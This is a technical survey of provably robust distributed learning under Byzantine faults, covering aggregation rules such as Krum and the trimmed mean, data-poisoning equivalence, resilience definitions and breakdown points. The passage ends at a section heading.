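# Provably robust distributed learning: definitions, breakdown points and convergence guarantees under Byzantine faults

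## Distributed training and the faulty worker

Distributed machine learning trains one model on many machines at once. Usually, a central server keeps the model's parameters, and n other machines, called workers, each hold a share of the data and compute how the parameters should change to fit it. The server combines their results into one update, sends out the new parameters, and the cycle repeats. A worker may return a wrong result because of a software bug, a hardware error, corrupt data or an attacker in control of the machine. Provably robust distributed learning studies training procedures that are mathematically guaranteed to succeed despite such workers, and the limits on what any procedure can guarantee. It takes its fault model from distributed computing and most of its proof techniques from optimisation and robust statistics.

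### One round of training

Write θ for the model's parameters, a vector of d real numbers. Worker i holds a dataset $D_i$, and its local loss is the model's average error on that dataset:

$$\mathcal{L}_i(\theta) = \frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{z \in D_i} \ell(\theta, z),$$

where $\ell(\theta, z)$ measures the error on the single data point z. The gradient $\nabla \mathcal{L}_i(\theta)$ is the vector of partial derivatives of this loss. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small enough step the opposite way lowers the loss. When every worker is honest, the quantity to minimise is the average loss $\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathcal{L}_i$.

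The standard algorithm is distributed gradient descent. As Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, set it out, round t goes like this:

1. The server sends the current parameters $\theta_{t-1}$ to all workers.
2. Each honest worker computes $g_t^{(i)} = \nabla \mathcal{L}_i(\theta_{t-1})$ on its own data and sends the result back.
3. The server averages the n vectors and sets $\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \gamma \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_t^{(i)}$.

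Here γ > 0 is the step size, or learning rate. Averaging is the obvious choice in step 3 because the average of the local gradients equals the gradient of the average loss, by linearity of differentiation. The n workers together therefore make the same update as one machine holding all the data.

A gradient over a whole dataset takes a lot of computation, so each worker usually computes a stochastic gradient from a small random sample. This estimate is correct on average and has variance at most σ². Averaging n independent estimates divides that variance by n, which is a major reason to use many workers.

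### Smoothness, strong convexity and the PL inequality

How fast the loop converges depends on the shape of the loss. Nearly every proof in the field starts from smoothness. A loss is L-smooth if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved:

$$\|\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta) - \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta')\| \le L\,\|\theta - \theta'\| \quad \text{for all } \theta, \theta'.$$

It follows that the loss never rises above a parabola of curvature L:

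$$\mathcal{L}(\theta') \le \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \langle \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta), \theta' - \theta\rangle + \tfrac{L}{2}\|\theta' - \theta\|^2.$$

Put one gradient step with γ = 1/L into this bound and it becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_t) \le \mathcal{L}(\theta_{t-1}) - \tfrac{1}{2L}\|\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta_{t-1})\|^2,$$

so every round lowers the loss by an amount that depends on how steep the loss still is. The total drop over T rounds cannot exceed $\mathcal{L}(\theta_0) - \mathcal{L}^*$, where $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the lowest possible value. Adding up the T inequalities shows that at least one of the points visited has squared gradient norm at most $2L(\mathcal{L}(\theta_0) - \mathcal{L}^*)/T$. This is the standard 1/T rate for smooth losses. It promises a nearly flat point, which on a non-convex loss may be far from the minimum.

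Convergence depends on the step size. For the one-dimensional loss x², with L = 2, a step size of 1/L = 1/2 reaches the minimum in one round, while any step size above 2/L = 1 moves further from it every round.

A guarantee about the loss itself needs a second assumption. The textbook one is μ-strong convexity, under which the loss also never falls below a parabola of curvature μ > 0:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta') \ge \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \langle \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta), \theta' - \theta\rangle + \tfrac{\mu}{2}\|\theta' - \theta\|^2 \quad \text{for all } \theta, \theta'.$$

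This rules out a lot. Even linear regression by least squares can fail it, because with redundant features a whole line of parameter vectors fits equally well. The weaker Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality, which Boris Polyak and Stanisław Łojasiewicz each published in 1963, asks only that the gradient be large wherever the loss is far from its minimum:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta)\|^2 \ge \mu\,(\mathcal{L}(\theta) - \mathcal{L}^*) \quad \text{for all } \theta.$$

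Strong convexity implies PL with the same μ, which follows from minimising both sides of the strong-convexity inequality over θ′. The converse is false. Least squares always satisfies PL, even when it is not strongly convex, and the non-convex function x² + 3 sin² x satisfies it with μ = 1/32.

The payoff is a very short proof, which Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, made popular. Replace the squared gradient in the one-round bound by its PL lower bound, subtract $\mathcal{L}^*$ from both sides, and repeat for T rounds:

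$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_T) - \mathcal{L}^* \le \left(1 - \tfrac{\mu}{L}\right)^T (\mathcal{L}(\theta_0) - \mathcal{L}^*).$$

The gap shrinks by a constant factor per round, which optimisers call linear convergence. The rate depends on the condition number L/μ. With L/μ = 100, cutting the gap a thousandfold takes about 690 rounds. *Conditions for linear convergence of the gradient method for non-convex optimization* (Abbaszadehpeivasti, de Klerk and Zamani, 2022) proves that, for smooth losses, PL is necessary as well as sufficient for linear convergence to the optimal value, so no weaker assumption would guarantee it.

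Stochastic gradients slow convergence. Suppose the expected squared norm of each stochastic gradient is at most C². Karimi and colleagues show that a constant step size γ < 1/(2μ) still gives linear convergence, but only down to a level of LC²γ/(4μ), where noise in the gradients prevents further progress. Step sizes that shrink over time remove that level but give a slower rate, LC²/(2μ²T). Without PL, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, give the optimal rate for the average squared gradient norm as order σ/√(nT), so having four times as many honest workers halves the error. Garrigos and Gower (2023), in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*, collect proofs for many such cases.

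PL has two weaknesses that matter in a distributed setting. First, it implies that every point with zero gradient is a global minimum. Typical deep neural networks violate this, so theorems meant to cover them usually bound the gradient rather than the loss. Second, averaging does not always preserve PL. The mean of the local losses inherits their smoothness and strong convexity, but Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2026) point out in *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper*, a retrospective on their earlier work, that the sum of two PL functions need not be PL. For example, suppose one worker has the loss x² + 3 sin² x and another has the same curve shifted right by π. At x = π/2, halfway between the two minima, the local gradients are π and −π. They cancel, and the average loss has a local maximum there, which PL does not allow. A proof for many workers therefore has to assume PL of the average loss directly.

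### Byzantine faults

A Byzantine fault is one that places no restriction on how the faulty machine behaves. A Byzantine worker may send any vector, including one that looks ordinary, so it can be harder to notice than a crashed machine, which goes silent. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), in which Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease described generals around a fortress who must agree by messenger whether to attack, although some of them are traitors. A traitor can tell one general to attack and another to retreat, just as a faulty computer can show different symptoms to different observers.

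Suppose f of the n workers are Byzantine and the server does not know which ones. The sensible goal is to minimize the honest loss, which is the average loss over the n − f honest workers, since a Byzantine worker's data may be meaningless or may not exist.

State machine replication, in which all machines agree on every step, is a classical remedy for faults in distributed computing. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) explain in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* why it is poorly suited to training. If all workers agree on a data sample and each recomputes the update from it, they no longer divide the work, which defeats the purpose of using many machines. If they instead vote on updates that individual workers propose, nobody can check that a proposal came from an honest calculation on real data. Agreement protocols ensure consistency, not correctness, so they do not detect a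 worker that sends the same wrong gradient to everyone.

The server's aggregation rule is a function F that combines the n received vectors into one. Blanchard and colleagues assume a reliable server and workers that report in synchronous rounds, and they treat a message that fails to arrive as the zero vector. Their Byzantine workers know F, see the honest vectors and can collude.

### One faulty worker defeats any weighted average

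Suppose the server uses a linear combination

$$F(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \sum_{i=1}^n \lambda_i x_i$$

with fixed non-zero weights. Plain averaging is the case $\lambda_i = 1/n$. Let worker n be Byzantine and pick any target vector U. Blanchard and colleagues prove that this one worker can make the output equal U. It sends

$$x_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\lambda_i x_i\Big).$$

In F this message gets multiplied by $\lambda_n$, the honest terms cancel, and U is what remains.

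Adding honest workers does not protect plain averaging, because one Byzantine worker among a thousand can compensate by sending a longer vector. Weighting the workers differently does not help either, unless the server gives the faulty worker weight zero, which requires knowing which worker is faulty. An attacker can choose U to be minus the true gradient, so that every round moves in a direction that increases the loss. A worker that cannot see the honest messages cannot control the average this precisely, but it can still push the average arbitrarily far away.

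Suppose four honest workers send 0, 1, 2 and 3, whose mean is 1.5, and a faulty fifth worker sends 100. The mean of all five is then 21.2. If the faulty worker had sent −56, the mean would have been −10. The median of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 100 is 2, and so is the trimmed mean, which drops the smallest and largest numbers and averages the rest. Both remain 2 if the faulty worker sends a million instead, and they stay between 1 and 2 whatever it sends. They can still differ from the honest mean by up to 0.5, and the server cannot correct this error without knowing which worker is faulty.

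Some non-linear rules are also unsafe. Blanchard and colleagues show that two colluding workers can defeat the rule that picks the received vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. In the example, the first Byzantine worker has already moved the mean to 21.2. Suppose a sixth worker, also Byzantine, sends 21.2. The mean of all six numbers is still 21.2, and the input nearest the mean always has the smallest sum of squared distances, so the server picks 21.2.

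### The aggregation rules in common use

The rules below all limit the pull of remote vectors. Their inputs are $x_1, \dots, x_n$, of which up to f are Byzantine.

- The coordinate-wise median takes the ordinary median of the n values in each coordinate separately.
- The coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops the f largest and f smallest values in each coordinate and averages the remaining n − 2f.
- The geometric median is the point v that minimises the sum of distances $\sum_i \|v - x_i\|$. It need not be one of the inputs, and in one dimension it is the ordinary median.
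- Krum gives each vector a score, the sum of squared distances to its n − f nearest vectors (itself included), and outputs the vector with the lowest score.
- MultiKrum averages the m vectors with the lowest Krum scores, so that Krum is the case m = 1.
- Centered clipping starts from a guess v, usually the previous round's output, shortens every difference $x_i - v$ to length at most τ, and adds the average of the shortened differences to v. The server may repeat the step.

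Krum fixes the rule that failed against two colluders by leaving out the vectors farthest from each vector when scoring it. With the six numbers above and f = 2, 1 and 2 both score 6 and 21.2 scores above 1,100, so Krum outputs 1 or 2 depending on how it breaks the tie. Krum compares every pair of vectors, so its running time grows with n², compared with n for centered clipping.

Definitions of Krum differ slightly from paper to paper. Blanchard and colleagues summed over the n − f − 2 nearest other vectors and needed 2f + 2 < n. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) changed the count to n − f − 1, which raises the tolerance to any f < n/2. With 20 workers, Krum can then tolerate nine faulty ones instead of eight. The version in the list comes from *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026). It selects the same vector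 as the 2022 version, because it only adds the vector's zero distance to itself and divides every score by n − f.

Centered clipping, which Karimireddy and colleagues proposed, limits each worker's influence without discarding any worker's value. On the original five numbers, starting from v = 1 with τ = 2, the differences from v are −1, 0, 1, 2 and 99. Clipping reduces 99 to 2, and adding the average of the clipped differences, 0.8, to v gives an output of 1.8. The faulty worker can contribute at most τ/n = 0.4 in either direction in one step.

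On the same five numbers, MultiKrum with m = 4 drops 100 and returns 1.5, the honest mean. If the Byzantine worker sends 3.5 instead, the honest 0 has the worst score, so MultiKrum drops it and returns 2.375, which is farther from the honest mean than the plain mean of 1.9. A message just outside the honest range can do more damage than an extreme one, so a few sample attacks are poor evidence that a rule is safe. A proof of robustness needs a bound that holds for every possible message.

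### Open participation in practice

Unvetted machines already train large language models. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens by internet participants who could join without approval. A validator scores submitted updates, mainly by testing on small batches of data whether they lower the loss, and selects which to use. The participants' machines then scale the selected updates relative to their median norm and average them. Scaling prevents an oversized update, like the 100 above, from dominating the average, but it doesn't limit an update's direction, so much of the protection has to come from the validator. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports a 40-day open run in which 330 contributor nodes trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model with no central server on the training path.

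## Which faults are allowed and what counts as success

An open training run accepts unvetted workers. Calling it robust is meaningful only if we specify what those workers can do (the fault model) and what the trained model must achieve despite them (the target). For example, how well averaging the workers' updates performs depends heavily on the fault model. A single Byzantine worker can move the mean to any value, but if faulty workers can only mislabel their own data, the mean can have a better guarantee than the aggregation rules meant to replace it.

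### How many faulty workers, and what they know

The bound f is an assumption that the server cannot check. A theorem for f = 2 covers runs with zero, one or two Byzantine workers, but not three. In *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021) point out that a run with exactly f Byzantine workers can look identical to a run with fewer, so they require a good result for every group of n − f honest workers. The server can identify a faulty worker only if that worker sends nothing. If every honest message arrives on time, a silent worker must be faulty, and the server can drop it and lower both n and f.

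The bound also fails if one attacker can register as many workers as it likes. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance, but that is hard where accounts are free. For example, *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) cites Facebook's removal of around 6 billion fake accounts in 2019.

Most theorems share Blanchard and colleagues' assumption that Byzantine workers see the honest messages and collude. Few real attackers can do this, but a guarantee that holds against such an attacker also holds against every weaker one. Impossibility results are most convincing when they restrict the attacker, because they then apply to stronger attackers too. Liu and colleagues prove that a certain accuracy cannot be achieved even when the server sees every worker's whole loss function and each faulty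 worker must commit to one fixed function.

Keeping the honest messages secret offers limited protection. Under plain averaging, a worker that knows the step size can compare two successive parameter vectors, work out the sum of last round's gradients and subtract its own. Honest gradients usually change little between rounds, so the worker can use this sum to choose its next message. Farhadkhani and colleagues call this the counter-gradient attack. They tested it on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with one attacker against ten honest users who had 6,000 images each. The attacker wanted a model that reads 0 as 1, 1 as 2 and so on. It succeeded unless the system capped the length of each user's gradient.

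### Workers that switch sides

Karimireddy and colleagues assume that the set of Byzantine workers never changes. They need this assumption because their lower bound shows that no algorithm converges if a different set can be faulty in every round. A worker's past behaviour then gives no information about its next message. In practice, however, the set can change: machines fail intermittently, a software update can introduce or remove a fault, and an attacker may behave well for a while to avoid detection.

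How much switching is tolerable? Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024), in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, answer this for workers that all draw data from the same distribution. Their method avoids long memory by collecting more gradients within a round. The server draws a random number J, equal to j with probability $2^{-j}$, and each worker computes $2^J$ stochastic gradients. The server then aggregates the workers' averages robustly at three batch sizes, 1, $2^{J-1}$ and $2^J$, which gives $g^0$, $g^{J-1}$ and $g^J$, and it updates the model with

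$$g^0 + 2^J\,(g^J - g^{J-1}).$$

The factor $2^J$ cancels the probability of drawing J, so on average the differences telescope and leave the aggregate of a very large batch, up to about T gradients per worker in a run of T rounds. Large batches have little noise in which a Byzantine worker can hide, yet the average number of gradients each worker computes per round grows only like log T.

A worker that switches between rounds does no extra harm here, because the method uses nothing from earlier rounds. This is consistent with the impossibility result, which concerns workers that each contribute one noisy gradient per round. A worker that turns Byzantine in the middle of a batch is more dangerous, since it can make the difference $g^J - g^{J-1}$ huge. The server therefore skips the correction whenever the difference is larger than honest noise would explain. Let s be the number of rounds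 with such a switch. Then

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)\|^2 = \tilde{O}\!\left(V\sqrt{\frac{L\,\Delta\,c}{T}} + V^2 c\,\frac{s}{T}\right),$$

where $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithms, V is the largest possible noise in a stochastic gradient, Δ is the initial gap between the loss and its minimum, and c = 2κ + 1/n. The coefficient κ measures how far the aggregation rule can stray from the honest mean.

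The first term is the rate for a fixed set of Byzantine workers. The second term is no larger, up to the hidden factors, as long as s is at most of order √T, or about 100 switching rounds in a run of 10,000. With 1,000 switching rounds, the second term is ten times as large. Training still converges as long as s grows more slowly than T.

The guarantee requires every stochastic gradient to lie within V of the true one, a strong assumption that rules out even Gaussian noise. It also requires Byzantine workers to be a minority at every moment.

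Dorfman and colleagues compared their method with worker momentum, in which each worker sends a running average of its gradients. They used 17 workers, 8 of them Byzantine, and chose a new Byzantine set every K rounds. Momentum averaged over roughly the last 100 rounds failed at K = 100, while momentum over roughly 10 rounds still worked at K = 20. Their method was stable at every K they tried, down to 5. These runs omitted the check on the correction, so they don't test the full method. In the mildest of three settings on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the 10-round momentum did slightly better than their method.

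### What the server can be trusted with

Nearly all of these results assume a server that follows the protocol. *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization* (Gupta and Vaidya, 2020) notes that workers don't need one if every pair can communicate and f < n/3. The workers can then simulate the server with a broadcast protocol that ensures all honest workers receive the same message.

Whether the server has clean data of its own matters just as much. The standard fault model gives it none, but the validator in the Covenant-72B run had data on which to test updates, and so had more information than the n messages contain. Many impossibility proofs construct two situations in which the server receives identical messages, and a server with clean data can tell the two apart. But the data must resemble what honest workers hold, or the server will penalise an honest worker whose data is unusual. Peng,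 Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, also object to one such defence on privacy grounds.

### Arbitrary messages or poisoned data

Critics call arbitrary messages unrealistic when the machines belong to trusted owners and only the data comes from strangers. A data-poisoning attacker supplies false data, but the machines still follow the protocol, so every message is a gradient computed correctly from the data supplied.

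Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that in one setting this restriction does not weaken the attacker. They study personalised learning, in which each user i trains a model $\theta_i$ and a penalty ties it to a shared model ρ. The system minimises

$$\sum_i \Big(\mathcal{L}_i(\theta_i) + \lambda\|\rho - \theta_i\|^2\Big).$$

Suppose an attacker can drive ρ to some target by sending false gradients. According to their theorem, the attacker can also bring ρ as close to that target as it likes with a false dataset alone, and the converse holds too. The proof has two steps:

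1. If the attacker's false gradients converge to a vector g while ρ converges to the target, then constantly reporting the model "target minus g/(2λ)" has the same effect, because the penalty's gradient at the target is then exactly g.
2. The attacker labels a large amount of data with that model. The system learns the model from the data, just as it would for an honest user.

The second step requires local PAC\* learning, which means that a user who supplies enough data consistent with some model must end up with that model, whatever other users send. The theorem also assumes convex losses, a constant step size and false gradients that converge. Linear and logistic regression satisfy the learning condition if each local loss is a sum over data points, so that a user with more data has more influence. If the loss is an average instead, the penalty keeps pulling the user's model towards ρ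 however much data the user supplies, and the second step fails.

The theorem generally does not cover deep networks. Swapping two neurons changes the parameters but not the function the network computes, so data cannot determine a unique parameter vector. The theory can still apply when users train only the last layer.

Despite the equivalence, the two attacks are not equally easy to carry out. In linear regression, one false data point is enough, but its features must grow in proportion to the number of users, so a simple outlier check could catch it. The attacker can avoid detection by using ordinary-looking points, but the number required then grows with the square of the number of users. On MNIST, a construction that needed fewer points succeeded with 2,000 poisoned points against 60,000 honest ones.

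Peng and colleagues restrict the attacker further by assuming that faulty workers follow the protocol exactly but have wrong labels on otherwise genuine data. Let δ be the fraction of faulty workers, ξ the largest distance between an honest worker's gradient and the average honest gradient, and A the largest distance between a faulty worker's gradient and that average. The mean over all workers is (1 − δ) times the honest mean plus δ times the faulty mean, so without sampling noise its error is at most δA.

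A robust rule has error at most ρξ, where ρ now denotes the rule's accuracy constant. No rule can have ρ below δ/(1 − 2δ) when δ is at most 1/3. With one poisoned worker in ten, the best possible bound for a robust rule is 0.125ξ, compared with 0.1A for the mean. The mean has the better guarantee when A is less than 1.25ξ.

That happens when honest workers hold very different data. For softmax regression, a standard linear classifier, the size of the features limits how much wrong labels can change a gradient. If each honest worker has examples of just one class, ξ reaches the same order as A. Peng and colleagues prove that an algorithm with no way of knowing which workers are honest can then beat the plain mean by at most a constant factor.

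Their experiments used ten workers, one of them poisoned. The mean was the most accurate rule on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 when each worker held a single class, but it was clearly the worst at softmax regression on MNIST when the data was spread evenly.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because they assume different attackers. Peng and colleagues get a bounded A because genuine features limit the gradients and each worker's loss is an average. The attacker in the equivalence theorem can invent features or gain influence by adding data. Anyone who relies on the mean therefore needs to be sure that workers can falsify only labels.

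### The honest loss, and weighted versions of it

The natural target would be the average loss over all n workers, but no algorithm can reach it. Suppose a Byzantine worker's true loss is (θ − c)², while all its messages match the loss θ². Nothing the server receives depends on c, and c could be a million. Hence the choice of the honest loss as the target. In symbols, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{H}}\mathcal{L}_i(\theta),$$

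where $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of honest workers.

Even this target is often too ambitious. Suppose one of three workers is Byzantine. The honest workers have losses θ² and (θ − 2)², whose average is minimized at 1, and the Byzantine worker acts as if its loss were (θ + 2)². The server would receive the same messages if the worker with loss (θ − 2)² were the faulty one, and then the right answer would be −1. Whatever the server outputs is therefore off by at least 1 in one of the two cases.

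Su and Vaidya (2015) responded with a weaker target in *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization*. The output must minimise some weighted combination $\sum_{i\in\mathcal{H}}\alpha_i\mathcal{L}_i$ of honest losses, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. Ideally, all weights would be equal. For losses of a single variable, they show that an algorithm can guarantee at most $|\mathcal{H}| - f$ non-zero weights. In the example, that is one weight out of two. The output 0 meets the target in both cases by ignoring one honest worker completely.

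A weighted combination can therefore be a poor substitute for the honest loss. For example, any point between 0 and 2 minimises some weighted combination of θ² and (θ − 2)². A useful guarantee also has to state how many weights are positive and give a lower bound on those weights.

Crash faults, where faulty workers can only stop sending messages, allow a better target than Byzantine faults do. *Fault-Tolerant Multi-Agent Optimization* (Su and Vaidya, 2015) defines a target that gives the losses of all surviving workers full, equal weight and counts only the losses of crashed workers partially.

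### Exact recovery and 2f-redundancy

Gupta and Vaidya prove that, for convex differentiable losses, an algorithm can minimise the honest loss exactly if and only if the workers satisfy 2f-redundancy, meaning that the total loss of any n − 2f honest workers has the same minimisers as the total loss of all honest workers.

Suppose four workers estimate an unknown point (x, y), which is really (1, 2), and at most one of them is Byzantine. Each has measured one linear combination of the coordinates without error:

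- Worker 1 has x = 1.
- Worker 2 has y = 2.
- Worker 3 has x + y = 3.
- Worker 4 has x − y = −1.

Each worker's loss is its squared measurement error, which is zero along a whole line. Any two of the four lines cross only at (1, 2), and n − 2f = 2, so 2f-redundancy holds. If worker 4 lies and reports x − y = 1, the other three lines still meet at (1, 2). No other point lies on three lines, because it would have to lie on two honest workers' lines, which cross only at (1, 2). The server can therefore pick (1, 2) with certainty. Without worker 3, n − 2f would be 1, and a single line does not determine the point. The server would have three lines crossing in pairs at three different points and no way to choose between them.

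Getting an exactly right answer requires redundancy. Suppose every worker is honest in one run, while in another worker i is Byzantine but behaves exactly as before. The server receives the same messages in both runs, so it outputs the same point $\hat\theta$. For $\hat\theta$ to be exactly right in both, the gradients at $\hat\theta$ must sum to zero with worker i and without it. Subtracting one sum from the other gives $\nabla\mathcal{L}_i(\hat\theta) = 0$. The argument works for every i, so a single point must minimise every worker's loss.

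This is a strong requirement. It holds when all workers have the same data distribution and each loss is an exact average over that distribution. It can also hold when workers have different data, as the measurement example shows and as *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Federated Local SGD under 2f-Redundancy* (2021) notes. But real workers have finite samples, and a little noise in the four measurements would stop the lines from meeting at one point.

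### Approximate resilience, in distance or in loss

Liu and colleagues relax both the redundancy condition and the resilience guarantee in the theorem. Under (2f, ε)-redundancy, removing up to f workers from any group of n − f moves the minimisers of the group's total loss by at most ε. They call an algorithm (f, ε)-resilient if, for every group of n − f honest workers, its output is within distance ε of a minimiser of the group's total loss.

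They show that a deterministic algorithm can be (f, ε)-resilient only if (2f, ε)-redundancy holds. The proof generalises the example with θ² and (θ − 2)². Removing one of those honest workers moves the minimiser by 1, and the Byzantine worker creates a mirror image at the same distance on the other side. In the other direction, (2f, ε)-redundancy is enough to achieve distance 2ε:

1. Each worker sends its whole loss function.
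2. For every group of n − f workers, the server finds a minimiser of the group's total loss. It then measures how far this point is from the minimisers of each subgroup of n − 2f.
3. The server outputs the minimiser of the group whose largest such distance is smallest.

An all-honest group has distances of at most ε, so the winning group does too. The winning group shares at least n − 2f workers with any all-honest group of n − f. The output is within ε of a minimiser for these shared workers, and that minimiser is within ε of a minimiser for the honest group.

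This algorithm is impractical at scale, since n = 100 and f = 10 already give about 17 trillion groups. Liu and colleagues also analyse ordinary gradient descent in which the server keeps only the n − f shortest gradients. It reaches a distance proportional to ε, but the proof requires f/n < 1/(1 + 2L/μ). For a condition number L/μ of 100, that means fewer than one Byzantine worker in 201.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, use the same name for a guarantee about the loss:

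$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\hat\theta) - \min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta) \le \varepsilon.$$

The rest of this report uses (f, ε)-resilience in this sense. Allouah and colleagues replace the redundancy assumption with a bound on how much honest gradients differ. No meaningful guarantee is possible without some bound of this kind.

Liu and colleagues prefer distance because the gap in loss depends on scale. Multiplying every loss by a thousand multiplies the gap by a thousand, though the minimiser stays the same. But distance also changes with the units of the parameters, and it can mislead for neural networks, where two parameter vectors that are far apart may define the same function. For training a model, the loss is usually the better measure because training is meant to reduce it.

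For a smooth and strongly convex honest loss with minimiser $\theta^*$, one can convert between the two:

$$\tfrac{\mu}{2}\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\hat\theta) - \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta^*) \le \tfrac{L}{2}\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|^2.$$

Converting a bound on the loss gap into a bound on the distance to the minimizer, and back, can loosen it by a factor of L/μ. With μ = 1 and L = 100, a loss gap of 0.01 guarantees a distance of at most 0.14, but that distance only guarantees a loss gap of at most about 1.

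Gupta and Vaidya also define weak resilience, a guarantee that needs no redundancy. The algorithm may disregard up to u honest workers, and the total loss of the rest at its output must not exceed the lowest possible total for all honest workers. An algorithm can achieve this for non-negative losses whenever u ≥ f and Byzantine workers are a minority, even if the workers' losses have nothing in common. The guarantee can allow a wide range of outputs. For example, if the honest losses are θ² and (θ − 2)², the lowest total is 2, so with u = 1 every point from about −1.41 to 3.41 satisfies it.

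### Stationary points

For a general non-convex loss, finding the global minimum is intractable even when every worker is honest. Theorems for such losses aim for an approximate stationary point instead, a place where the honest loss is nearly flat:

$$\mathbb{E}\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\hat\theta)\|^2 \le \varepsilon.$$

A point with zero gradient need not minimize the loss. For example, the loss (θ² − 1)² has zero gradient at θ = 0, which is a local maximum with loss 1, while the minima at −1 and 1 have loss 0. Karimireddy and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee allows training to end at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss still decreases in some direction. They note that a method by Allen-Zhu and colleagues provably reaches a local minimum, but it requires the stronger assumption that the noise is bounded.

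Many of these theorems, including the result on switching workers, bound the squared gradient norm averaged over all T rounds. Such a bound applies to a model picked at random from the run, but in practice people keep the last one.

An attacker can also do harm without violating the criterion. If the honest loss has a deep valley and a shallow one, Byzantine workers might steer training into the shallow one early on and then behave honestly. The gradient is zero at the bottom of the shallow valley too, so the guarantee holds even though training ends at a higher loss.

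Under the PL inequality, a squared gradient norm of at most ε implies a loss gap of at most ε/(2μ). If μ is small, the gap can be large even when the gradient is small. With ε = 0.01 and μ = 0.001, the honest loss may be as much as 5 above its minimum.

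## How many faulty workers can be tolerated, and the error no algorithm avoids

For any target a theorem uses, there is a fraction of Byzantine workers at which no algorithm can meet that target. Below that fraction, some error usually remains no matter how long training runs. The proofs of both facts grew out of a question statisticians first asked about averages, namely how much of a sample has to be wrong before an estimate is worthless.

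### The breakdown point of an estimator

An estimator T turns a sample of n numbers into one number, as the mean and the median do. Frank Hampel introduced the breakdown point of an estimator in 1968, and David Donoho and Peter Huber gave a simpler version for finite samples in 1983. Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, write the finite version as

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\min\Big\{k : \sup_{x'} |T(x) - T(x')| = \infty\Big\},$$

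where x′ ranges over all samples that differ from x in at most k entries. In words, it is the smallest fraction of the sample that someone has to replace in order to move the estimate arbitrarily far.

The breakdown point of the mean is 1/n, because adding nM to a single number moves the mean by M, for any M. For the median it is ⌊(n+1)/2⌋/n. In the sample 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, an attacker who replaces two numbers cannot push the median outside the range from 0 to 4, but replacing three with a million makes the median a million, so the breakdown point is 3/5. As n grows, the breakdown point tends to 0 for the mean and 1/2 for the median.

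Other estimators besides the median also have a breakdown point of 1/2. Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, considers estimators that choose T to minimise $\sum_i \rho(x_i - T)$, where ρ is a symmetric penalty. If the slope of ρ is bounded and never decreases, the breakdown point is 1/2. The median is the case ρ(x) = |x|.

No estimator can do better if it follows shifts, meaning that adding λ to every number adds λ to the estimate. To see why, take any sample with an even number of entries and alter it in two ways:

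- Add λ to every number in the second half.
- Subtract λ from every number in the first half.

Each altered sample keeps half of the original numbers. Subtracting λ from every entry of the first altered sample gives the second, so their estimates differ by exactly λ. At least one of these estimates must therefore be λ/2 or more from the original estimate, and the attacker can make λ arbitrarily large.

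Placing more requirements on an estimator can lower the limit further. Davies and Gather consider estimators of a point in the plane that must change in the same way as the data under every linear change of coordinates and every shift. If the sample is the three corners of an equilateral triangle, symmetry forces the estimate to be the centre. Moving one corner stretches the triangle and moves the estimate with it, so one bad point in three is enough to break the estimator.

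Weaker requirements allow estimators that never break down, such as one that outputs 0 for every sample. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, give a less trivial example that estimates the slope of a line by least squares and then clips it to between −n and n, where n is the sample size. No corruption can push the estimate outside that range, yet it converges to the true slope as the sample grows.

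A bounded output is too weak a requirement for training. A server that ignores every message and returns θ = 0 has a bounded output but is useless. Even a sensible rule like the median can stay bounded and still make the model worse. Suppose three honest workers send the gradients −1, 2 and 2, whose mean is 1, and two Byzantine workers both send −1. The median of the five numbers is −1. It has not broken down, because two Byzantine workers cannot move it outside the honest range from −1 to 2. But it has the opposite sign to the honest mean, so the server moves θ in the direction that increases the honest loss.

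A useful guarantee has to bound the error by something that shrinks as the honest workers come to agree.

### Why half is too many

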